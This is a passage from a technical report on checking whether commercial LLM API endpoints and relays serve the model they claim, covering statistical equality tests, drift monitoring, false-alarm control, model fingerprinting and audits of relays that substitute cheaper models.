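The rank test is also less affected by formatting. Hugging Face's endpoint for a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, it flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials, close to the rank test's 19%. The missing space is a real difference between the endpoints, but it isn't evidence of a different model.

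### When honest hosts differ from one another

Both tests start from the hypothesis that the endpoint behaves exactly like one particular reference, but an honest host's endpoint often behaves differently. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of graphics chip, the rank test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and Model Equality Testing in 8% to 14%, instead of the intended 5%. Commercial hosts also choose their own default temperatures, and some add a system prompt or penalize repeated words. They rarely document these choices.

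With enough data, a test will flag differences that don't matter in practice. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great. It answered yes 87.0% of the time, and 94.8% of the time when they wrote "R.A. Fisher" instead. One caption suggests that the second question also ended in "a great man", so the full stops may not explain the whole gap. With almost 169,000 answers to each question, the p-value was practically zero. Acharyya and colleagues call such a result statistically significant but not operationally significant.

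The remedy is a composite null, a hypothesis that nothing is wrong which covers many acceptable variants instead of one. Acharyya and colleagues measure how often the model answers yes to each of several harmless rewordings, and flag a problem only if the new rate is far from all of them. Gao and colleagues had already used a small composite null, accepting both 32-bit and 16-bit weights.

Allowing for differences between honest hosts reduces the test's power to detect a substituted model. Suppose honest hosts of the shop's model offer a refund in 70% to 85% of borderline cases, depending on their settings. A cheaper model that offers one in 78% of cases falls within that range, so this measure would not detect the substitution.

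Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* how much variation the null has to cover. Their test has a model pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours many times, and compares how often it picks each one. To try the test on honest relays, they kept the model the same and changed only the settings and instructions. With small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits, but some small changes caused frequent false alarms for the other three models. When the instructions required lowercase answers or a particular data format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits.

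Researchers disagree about which variations the null should include. Zhu and colleagues count their test's sensitivity to a wrong temperature as an advantage, since a host that lets customers set the temperature should apply it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) leaves temperature out of its audit because a host that charges by the token earns nothing extra by changing it. Zhu and colleagues want to know whether the behaviour is right, while the 2026 audit is meant to detect whether the host is cheating. The shop might care about both, but it needs a narrow null for the first question and a wide one for the second.

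### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL*, which TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, is the most thorough attempt at a null hypothesis wide enough to allow for honest variation. It relies on a difference between that variation and partial substitution. A higher temperature makes all of an endpoint's answers slightly less probable under the named model, whereas a host that sends one request in ten to another model produces mostly normal answers and a few very improbable ones.

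The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts, gets one answer to each, and runs the answers through a local copy of the named model. At each position *t*, the copy gives a probability for the token that the endpoint actually chose. The negative logarithm of this probability is the surprisal, s_t. The copy's probabilities also imply how large the surprisal should be on average, H_t, and how much it should vary, σ_t². The score for the whole answer is

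z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

This standardized surprisal measures how much more surprising the answer is than a typical answer from the model itself, in standard deviations. Suppose an answer contains four points at which the local copy would say "refund" with probability 73% and "exchange" with probability 27%, and every other token is certain. An answer with three refunds and one exchange scores about −0.1, which is typical. An answer with "exchange" at all four points, which the local copy would write about once in 190 tries, scores 3.3.

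The second step is to fit the temperature. The tester recalculates all the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero. This removes any shift that affects all 200 answers, while the unusual answers still stand out. In one set of simulations, replacing 10% of the answers moved the fitted temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57, so fitting didn't hide the substitution. Without this step, the test lost all its power in three of the four main settings.

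Finally, the tester counts the answers that score above 3. Some honest configurations produce several such answers, so the tester uses the local copy to simulate honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations that vary in temperature, penalties, prompt and precision. For each configuration, the tester finds the count that honest audits exceed only 5% of the time. The highest of these counts becomes the limit, which was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200 in the experiments.

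#### False alarms and detection rates

TokenRhythm tried the test on 26 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter and whose hosts appeared to be honest. The test's false-alarm rate was no higher than 0.069 on any of them. The company judged honesty from the hosts' documentation and a short check that they applied the temperature setting, so it can't rule out that a dishonest host's endpoint passed the test.

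The result also depends on which configurations the null includes. The Qwen developer's own endpoint penalizes repetition. When TokenRhythm left penalties out of its simulations, the test flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits, compared with 3.5% when penalties were included. Another host openly adds its own system prompt, which the null did not cover, and the test flagged that host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

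TokenRhythm measured power by replacing some of the named model's answers with real answers from cheaper or older models. The table gives the share of 200-request audits that detected a 10% substitution. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 33% | 69% |
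| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. In two of them, 400 requests raised the power to 0.62 and 0.71. In the third, where the old model came from its developer's platform and wrote long answers, more requests didn't help, and power never rose above 0.07 even when the old model wrote a quarter of the answers. The test detected the same old model from another host in 69% of audits, so the difference presumably lies in how the two hosts serve it. This gap matters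 because a host that hasn't updated its servers would still be serving the previous release.

The test mostly misses quantization as well. Endpoints that ran the models at 4 bits nearly always passed when the answers were short. When the answers were long, the Qwen endpoints still passed, but the Gemma endpoints failed 2% to 53% of audits.

TokenRhythm also ran Model Equality Testing and the Rank-based Uniformity Test with the same set of honest configurations and 200 requests. Neither detected any of the 10% substitutions. Both tests are sensitive to temperature, so a threshold high enough to accept the temperatures in the honest configurations also accepts a small share of answers from another model. The company adapted both tests itself, and its main version of Model Equality Testing used two answers per prompt instead of ten. When it used ten on the Qwen model, power was still zero with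 a quarter of the answers replaced. Cai and colleagues found something similar with a single reference, so the result is probably not just an artefact of the adaptation. It applies only to small rates of substitution and doesn't imply that the older tests would miss a complete swap.

An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in requests and needs two to eight minutes on one GPU. The furniture shop could afford that, but it would need someone who can run a model with 27 billion parameters and decide which configurations count as honest.

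### Where the reference comes from

The Rank-based Uniformity Test and API-TAIL both need the weights of the named model, so deployers can't use either to check an endpoint for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Model Equality Testing needs only text from a source the tester trusts, so it can be used on closed models when such a source is available.

A deployer that uses a relay can take the developer's own endpoint as the reference. Miao and colleagues do this with their test, which asks models to choose from short lists. They collected 5,000 reference answers per model, which cost $0.06 to $0.96 for each of the four models they priced. Checking a relay then took 250 requests and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. They tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, and for the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. However,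 harmless changes of settings can cause false alarms, and the questions are unusual enough that a relay could recognise them and pass them on to the genuine model.

A deployer can also compare hosts with one another, as Gao and colleagues did for Llama 3.1 405B, which was too large for them to run. If two hosts differ, though, the test doesn't show which one is wrong. Alternatively, the deployer can save an endpoint's answers today and use them as the reference next month. This tests for drift but doesn't verify the model's identity, because an endpoint that was already serving the wrong model when the deployer saved the answers will keep passing.

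A customer who buys directly from the developer of a closed model usually has no independent reference to compare against, because the developer's endpoint is the reference everyone else uses.

### Why a migration fails the test

A deployer that deliberately switches to another company's model can expect any of these tests to flag the new one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, with 250 answers from each model, the test distinguished models from different families every time. It distinguished two models from the same family, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1, in 53% to 75% of trials.

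Such a flag says nothing about quality, and the size of the distance says only a little. Gao and colleagues compared it with accuracy on 20 programming tasks and found an R² of 0.392, which means that distance accounts for about 39% of the variation in how far apart two versions are in accuracy. It does not predict which version is better. Their results for Llama-3.1 8B on these tasks show how loose the connection is:

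| Version or host | Tests that flagged it | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's weights, 32-bit | 10% | 67% |
| Meta's weights, 16-bit | 2% | 39% |
| Azure | 29% | 72% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 68% |
| Amazon | 100% | 52% |
| Groq | 98% | 26% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 6% |

Fireworks and Perplexity both failed every test, but Fireworks solved as many tasks as the 32-bit reference and Perplexity solved almost none. The audit accepted both versions of Meta's weights as correct, yet their accuracy differed by 28 percentage points, so accuracy can vary widely even among endpoints that pass. Gao and colleagues suggest checking the answers by hand when the distance between distributions is large. For a migration, the deployer would have to check them anyway, and decide beforehand on an equivalence margin, the largest loss of quality it will treat as no loss.

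## Monitoring one endpoint for changes at low cost

A deployer can check closed models for drift too, even when it buys directly from the developer, by comparing an endpoint's new answers with answers saved from it earlier. The main obstacle is cost, because the deployer has to test often to notice a change quickly.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimate that hourly Model Equality Testing costs $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. That pays for only one answer per prompt each hour, so the ten answers per prompt that the test needs take ten hours to collect. Collecting all ten every hour would cost ten times as much, and about four times that at Claude Fable 5.1 prices, before counting the model's thinking. DailyBench, a project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

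### Log probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost by requesting a single token. They send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output together with the log probabilities of the leading candidates. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests, ten in the main experiments. If ā_i is the earlier average for token *i*, b̄_i is the later one and *m* is the number of tokens, the distance is

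S = (1/m) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

Suppose the averages for two candidate tokens move from −0.22 and −1.61 to −0.30 and −1.35. The absolute changes are 0.08 and 0.26, so their mean, S, is 0.17. The tester then gets a p-value by shuffling the responses, as in Model Equality Testing.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights (pruning) or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The AUC in the table is the probability that a test on an altered model gives a larger distance than a test on the original, so guessing would score 0.5.

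| Method | AUC | Smallest pruning it detects reliably | Cost per year, sampling hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024 of the weights | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

The claimed 1,000-fold saving is the ratio of $146 to $0.14. The method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. It did much worse on LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less. On one model, a single LoRA step moved them about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The confidence intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the evidence that tracking costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate overall.

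Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. In the 2025 count, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter (23%) did. The share among the newest closed models may well be lower. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70.

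Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They set a very high threshold for flagging a change, so they probably missed small ones. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and the other two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

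### Why tied tokens are sensitive to small changes

A second method needs only the endpoint's text output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score. A very small change in the model can break the tie and change the output, but the same change makes no visible difference when one token is well ahead.

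The temperature determines how much a change in a word's score affects how often the model picks it. Suppose an update raises the score of "refund" by 0.02 and leaves the score of "exchange" unchanged. The table shows how often the model picks "refund" before and after the update.

| Temperature | If the two tokens were tied | If "refund" was already ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 73.1% → 73.5% |
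| 0.1 | 50% → 55% | Over 99.99% both times |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88% | Practically 100% both times |

With two tokens, the probability *p* of "refund" depends on the gap between the scores divided by the temperature *T*. A small change δ in the gap moves *p* by about p(1 − p)δ/T. A single draw has variance p(1 − p), so the squared ratio of signal to noise is

R² = p(1 − p) δ² / T²

When the tokens tie, *p* is ½ and R² = δ²/(4T²), which grows without bound as *T* approaches zero. When the first token leads by a gap *g*, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−g/T), which is faster than 1/T² grows, so R² falls to zero as *T* approaches zero. The number of draws needed to detect a small change is proportional to 1/R².

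Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tokens and for almost any direction in which the weights might change. They also prove that, for small changes, this ratio determines how often the best possible test misses the change.

Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur because scores can take any value. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to variation between identical requests. At a temperature of exactly zero, this variation makes a tied model give different answers, so the real frequencies need not be 50:50.

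### Black-Box Border Input Tracking

The method has two stages:

1. The tester sends many random prompts, each about one token long, three times at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. For five of these border inputs, the tester collects 50 reference answers each.
2. At each later check, the tester sends the five prompts three times each and compares the results with the reference.

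Three draws reveal a two-way tie 75% of the time. If one prompt in 100 is a border input, finding one takes about 400 requests with two draws per prompt, 399 with three and 456 with four, so the choice between two and three hardly matters.

Suppose the reference sample for one prompt has 25 "refund" and 25 "exchange", and all three new draws are "refund". The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency, is ½(|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5. The tie may have broken, but an intact tie also gives three identical draws 25% of the time, so the tester averages the distance over five prompts. If all five ties are intact, the average is usually near 0.25, and all five prompts give three identical draws only about once in 1,000 checks. If every tie has broken in favour of one of its two tokens, the average is 0.5 at every check.

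On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The claimed 30-fold saving is the ratio of $67 to $2.20.

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 102, or 78%. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the figure doesn't cover the most expensive models. Border inputs also depend on the host. An earlier search found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's endpoint but none on Amazon's after nearly 15,000 requests.

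In the monitoring trial, which was smaller than the search, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study, but the endpoints and alarm rules were different and 23 days is a short period. Together AI, a host of open-weight models, confirms one of the eight changes in its changelog. On January 29, 2026, it redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Another changelog entry may explain two more.

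### False alarms from daily tests

A daily test at the 5% level raises about 0.05 × 365 = 18 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changes, and the chance of at least one passes 50% after 14 days. Companies that use an AI model as a judge to score their product's answers commonly rerun a 5% test on the judge's recent scores whenever a new one arrives. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated this practice, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

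The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. A daily test would raise an alarm only when its p-value is below 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 5%. A shuffling test needs at least 7,300 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. The stricter limit also makes each test less powerful, so a small change may go unnoticed for longer.

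The shop could also repeat the test after every alarm and act only when both results are below 5%. If the two tests are independent, it can expect about one false alarm a year (365 × 0.0025). Tests that use the same saved answers aren't independent, because an unrepresentative set would affect both in the same way, so the shop should keep some saved answers aside for the second test.

A third method accumulates evidence from day to day, like a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the endpoint has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or worse, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The shop can therefore raise the alarm at $20. One valid rule multiplies the money each day by 1/(2√p), where *p* is that day's p-value. P-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03 on the first three days would turn $1 into about $25 and raise the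 alarm, though none is below 0.00014. An ordinary day with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the money by 0.71, so a real change takes longer to detect after a long quiet period unless the shop restarts the bet. This rule also requires each day's result to be independent of the earlier ones.

In the border-input trial, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. This rule removes most chance alarms, but it delays every real alarm and would miss a fault that lasts a day or two.

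### What can set off an alarm

A change alarm means that the distribution of outputs has probably shifted. The cause may be new weights, hardware or software. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence in the way just described. In December 2025 it raised an alarm for a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. In the log probability study, one alarm came from an endpoint whose tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text.

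Some endpoints vary so much that alarms carry little information. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra detected a change, while checks of the developer's own endpoint detected none.

None of these alarms shows whether the product got better or worse. The furniture shop would get the same alarm whether an update improved refund decisions, harmed them or affected only the response to "x". A lack of alarms is also only limited evidence that nothing changed. A provider could make answers shorter without affecting the first token, and a daily check of 15 requests would usually miss a fault that affects few requests, as Anthropic's misrouting did at first.

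If a company monitors its product with an AI judge, a falling score may also mean that the judge has changed. Li proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The product can't affect those scores, so if they shift, the judge has changed. In all 60 runs with a real change of judge version, this method identified the judge as the cause.

### Endpoints that don't suit these methods

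Border-input tracking needs a low temperature and a visible first token, and several of the newest models offer neither. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature the model accepts. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, returns an error for any other temperature, according to LiteLLM, a tool for calling many providers' models. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that thinking is always on. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature either, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as the model's lowest reasoning effort, whereas customers can still turn reasoning off for GPT-5.6. When a model reasons first, the tester pays for the reasoning tokens and may never see the first one. For that reason, Chauvin and colleagues couldn't test two endpoints on Amazon.

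An endpoint that ignores the temperature setting is worse than one that rejects it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, requests for Claude Opus 4.7 can include a temperature, but it has no effect. A tester who set it to zero would still get ordinary random answers, mistake many prompts for border inputs and end up with a much less sensitive test.

For such models, a deployer can use a text test that works at the default settings. Miao and colleagues designed one for relays, in which a model repeatedly picks from short lists. It also works for comparing an endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones. At Miao and colleagues' prices, a daily check would cost about $1 to $18 a year.

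### What to do after an alarm

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists several possible responses to an alarm, including an audit, human review, a fallback and suspending a feature. Which one is right depends on what a mistake would cost. The furniture shop could take these steps:

1. Repeat the check with new requests, and send large refunds to a person in the meantime.
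2. Look for a cause on its own side, such as an edited prompt, a software update or a new default setting at a relay, and read the provider's changelog.
3. Run the same check on another host of the model, if it has earlier answers from that host. If only one endpoint has changed, the cause is probably in that host's serving setup.
4. Run its own refund and order-lookup tests, since only these can show whether customers are affected. If the results are worse, it can switch to a fallback model or change the prompt.
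5. Send the provider the dated answers from before and after the change, and ask what happened.
6. If it accepts the new behaviour, collect a new reference and search for new border inputs, because the old ties may have broken.

The shop should keep the old reference as well. If it replaces the reference after every small change and deletes the old one, it can no longer measure how much the endpoint has changed since the shop first approved it.

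## Identifying a model from its answers

Monitoring can show the furniture shop that an endpoint has changed, but not which model is answering. Fingerprinting is a way to find out. A fingerprint is a set of recorded responses that lets a tester recognise a model later. The tester can compare an unknown endpoint's answers with the fingerprints of many models and pick the closest, or compare them only with the fingerprint of the model a relay advertises.

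An equality test such as Model Equality Testing reacts to any difference between two distributions of text, including one caused by a new system prompt. Fingerprint designers look for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers similarly whatever its settings. A good fingerprint should therefore raise fewer false alarms about honest relays, but is more likely to miss a small change such as quantization.

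Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that most models they tried didn't give the right name, and that several gave a competitor's. For example, openchat_3.5 gave its name as ChatGPT and Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, probably because their training data included text from OpenAI's models. Only one model gave its exact version. A relay can also put any name in the system prompt.

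### LLMmap

LLMmap sends a model eight prompts and uses a trained classifier to identify the model from its answers. Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 candidate prompts, including questions about the model's maker and training data, requests it ought to refuse, and sentences that mix languages. They then searched for the eight that worked best together. Wrong answers also help identify a model, since each model tends to give different ones.

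The classifier is a small neural network. Pasquini and colleagues collected answers from 42 models, each under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and other instructions, so that the classifier could learn which differences to ignore. They tested it with prompts and settings that were not used in training. It identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with three.

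This version can only return one of its 42 model names, even if the endpoint runs a different model. A second version turns the answers into a list of numbers and finds the nearest entry in a library, so a tester can add a new model without retraining the network. The second version was right 91% of the time for models included in the network's training and 81% for models added afterwards. The 81% figure matters more in practice because new models come out all the time.

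Later tests of LLMmap found different false-alarm rates. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, added 16 newer models to its library, and LLMmap misidentified five of them when each was served under its own name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, built their own database and measured a false-alarm rate of 3% on endpoints whose models they knew. Training may explain much of the difference, since Fang and colleagues kept the original network and only added entries to the library.

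### Single-token answers

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, identifies models by the answers they favour when asked to pick at random. When he asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max picked 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. His fingerprint records how often a model gives each answer to ten such questions (a number, a colour, a city and so on), each asked in four languages, which makes 40 sets of frequencies.

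To compare two sets of frequencies *p* and *q*, he uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ_i q_i log₂(q_i / m_i), where m_i = (p_i + q_i) / 2

The divergence is 0 if the two models' answer frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. If one model always picks 42 and another picks 42 and 37 equally often, the divergence is 0.31. The distance between two models is the average divergence over the 40 sets.

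Bruckner measured 165 models through OpenRouter for $34. The distance between two halves of the same model's answers was typically 0.14, compared with 0.46 between answers from two different models. A tester accepts the advertised name if the distance is below a threshold. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, the test wrongly flags 7.3% of endpoints that serve the advertised model and passes 7.3% of substitutes. Using only eight of the 40 sets, or about 120 one-word answers, raises both rates to 10.6%.

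An error rate of 7.3% is too high to justify accusing a relay based on one test. If 50 of 1,000 relays substituted models, the test would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 others, so most of the flagged relays would not have substituted a model.

Answers also vary between honest hosts of the same model. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model and found ten pairs farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Two different models are typically 0.46 apart, and a pair of hosts could meet his criterion at a much smaller distance, so he overstates the result when he says these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do. Still, GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud was 0.39 away from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service.

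The fingerprints also contain some information about a model's origins. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was 0.141 away from an open-weight Qwen model, about the same distance as between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about its cause. Further training can hide a model's origins. One Nvidia model documented as a derivative of Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

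Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, because they don't draw the visible word directly from their first-token probabilities. That rules out several of the newest closed models.

The relay test by Miao and colleagues also uses habitual choices, and it can estimate which substitute a relay uses and how often. Suppose the named model picks "7" 80% of the time and a cheaper one picks it 20% of the time. A relay that returns "7" in 68% of answers could be sending a fifth of its requests to the cheaper model, since 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. With several questions and a list of candidates, the tester looks for the substitute and the share that make the observed answers most probable. In simulations of complete substitution, five answers to each of five questions identified the right model 98% of the time. When the substitute wrote half the answers, the estimated share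 was typically off by about six percentage points with 250 answers. The tester can identify a substitute only if it is on the list.

### Knowledge Boundary Fingerprinting

Fang and colleagues use obscure facts instead of random choices. Nearly every model gives the correct boiling point for water, and no model does so for every chemical in a catalogue. The useful facts are between these extremes, where one model gives the same answer every time and other models often give a different one. Even a wrong boiling point helps identify a model that always gives it, because other models are unlikely to make the same error.

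The method, Knowledge Boundary Fingerprinting, has three stages:

1. **Find the questions.** The tester asks the reference, usually the developer's own endpoint, to propose obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and drug half-lives. The tester turns each one into a question and puts it to the reference three times, once at temperature zero and twice at 0.7. Only questions with consistent answers stay in the set. For a boiling point, consistent means within 3°C. The tester can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
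2. **Measure how often the reference disagrees with itself.** The tester asks all the remaining questions again and counts the answers that no longer match the record. Because this count is itself subject to chance, the tester uses a cautious upper limit for the true rate, p₀. It is the highest rate at which a count this low would still occur 1% of the time.
3. **Test the suspect.** The tester puts the same questions to the relay and counts the mismatches. A one-sided binomial test gives the probability of at least that many mismatches if the true rate were p₀. If it is below 5%, the tester flags the endpoint.

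With *n* usable answers and *k* mismatches, the probability in the third stage is

p = Σ_{i=k}^{n} C(n, i) p₀^i (1 − p₀)^{n−i}

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *n* questions.

Suppose the furniture shop buys access through a relay and has 300 questions for the advertised model. When it asks the developer's endpoint again, nine answers (3%) don't match the record. The upper limit p₀ is then about 6.2%, or 18 to 19 mismatches in 300, and the shop flags the relay if it gives 27 or more. With 24 mismatches, the p-value is 0.12 and the relay passes, although its mismatch rate is more than twice the reference's. With 30, the p-value is 0.007 and the shop flags it. The calculation treats the questions as independent, but the tester sends them in batches of ten, so a single bad response could produce several mismatches.

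#### Detection rates and cost

Fang and colleagues tried the method on 16 commercial endpoints. It detected all 155 substitutions they considered, in which the replacement was cheaper than the named model or in the same price class. They also retested each of the 16 models against its own record and rejected none. Sixteen retests can't establish a low false-alarm rate, because a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would pass all 16 about one time in 20. In September 2026 they ran another 28 retests, again without a rejection, which lowers the 17% figure to about 7%.

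The method is weaker when the replacement is more expensive than the named model, because a stronger model often gets the same obscure facts right. It detected 72 of 85 such cases.

Fang and colleagues tested their method on five models under six setups with different prompts or settings, such as a customer-support role or a higher temperature. It flagged none of the 30 honest endpoints and detected all 60 substitutions. LLMmap flagged 19 of the honest endpoints, and Model Equality Testing, which had only one reference setup to compare with, flagged 29. Fang and colleagues adapted the other two methods themselves, so the comparison may favour their own.

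One way to detect a relay that substitutes another model only some of the time is to send each batch of questions twice and compare the mismatches with those in a check of the reference. In the most favourable of eight simulated pairs, this test detected 95% of relays that sent 15% of requests to a cheaper model. For the same detection rate, relays had to send up to 34% of requests to the other cheaper models, and between 22% and 55% to models of the same class. The simulations reused saved answers and assumed that the relay picks requests at random.

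An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 at September 2026 prices, not counting the cost of building the fingerprint. In May 2026, building fingerprints for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total.

### Audits of relays

Miao et al. published their relay test in October 2026, but tried it only on models whose identity they already knew. Zhang et al. and Fang et al. audited relays that were selling access to customers.

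Zhang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs, relays that sell closed models in regions where the developers don't offer them. The relays use their own credentials and don't document where the answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three of the more popular ones with LLMmap, testing eight advertised models on each. The table shows the closest match in the library.

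| Advertised model | Relay A | Relay E | Relay H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same model | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same model |
| GPT-5-mini | Same model | Same model | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Same model |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Same model | Same model | Same model |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Same model | Same model | Same model |
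| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same model | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same model | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model but were unusually far from its record.

These matches are better evidence that something differs than of what the relay is running. Four of the 11 point to a newer or larger model from the same family, which would save a relay little or no money. Two relays' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test. A model that small is very unlikely to score so close to GPT-5. More likely, the library had no entry for what these relays were running, so LLMmap returned the nearest one it had. The distances were 60% to 80% larger than for the official endpoint,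 which supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues checked their procedure on six endpoints with known models and missed 5% of substitutions, but every substitute in that check was in the library.

Other matches fit the performance data better. Relay A's DeepSeek-Reasoner looked like DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning first, and the relay's version scored 39 points below the official one on the mathematics test.

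Fang and colleagues audited 11 relay platforms and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. They published results for each endpoint on six of the platforms, where they flagged 7 of 28, six of them Claude models. The size of the mismatch varied widely. On one platform, 48% of the answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the record, compared with 4% for the reference itself, while two of the seven flags were close to the threshold. Those two are weak evidence, because testing 28 honest endpoints at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce one or two flags by chance.

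The two studies suggest different answers on whether paying more helps. In Fang and colleagues' study, seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy, but their sample was only 24 endpoints from three relays. Price may be a better guide within a platform than between platforms, but neither study is large enough to settle this.

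Relays can also mislead customers in ways that fingerprinting doesn't detect, such as billing for more tokens than the model used. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examines relays' billing and tool permissions as well as their answers.

### What a mismatch shows about intent

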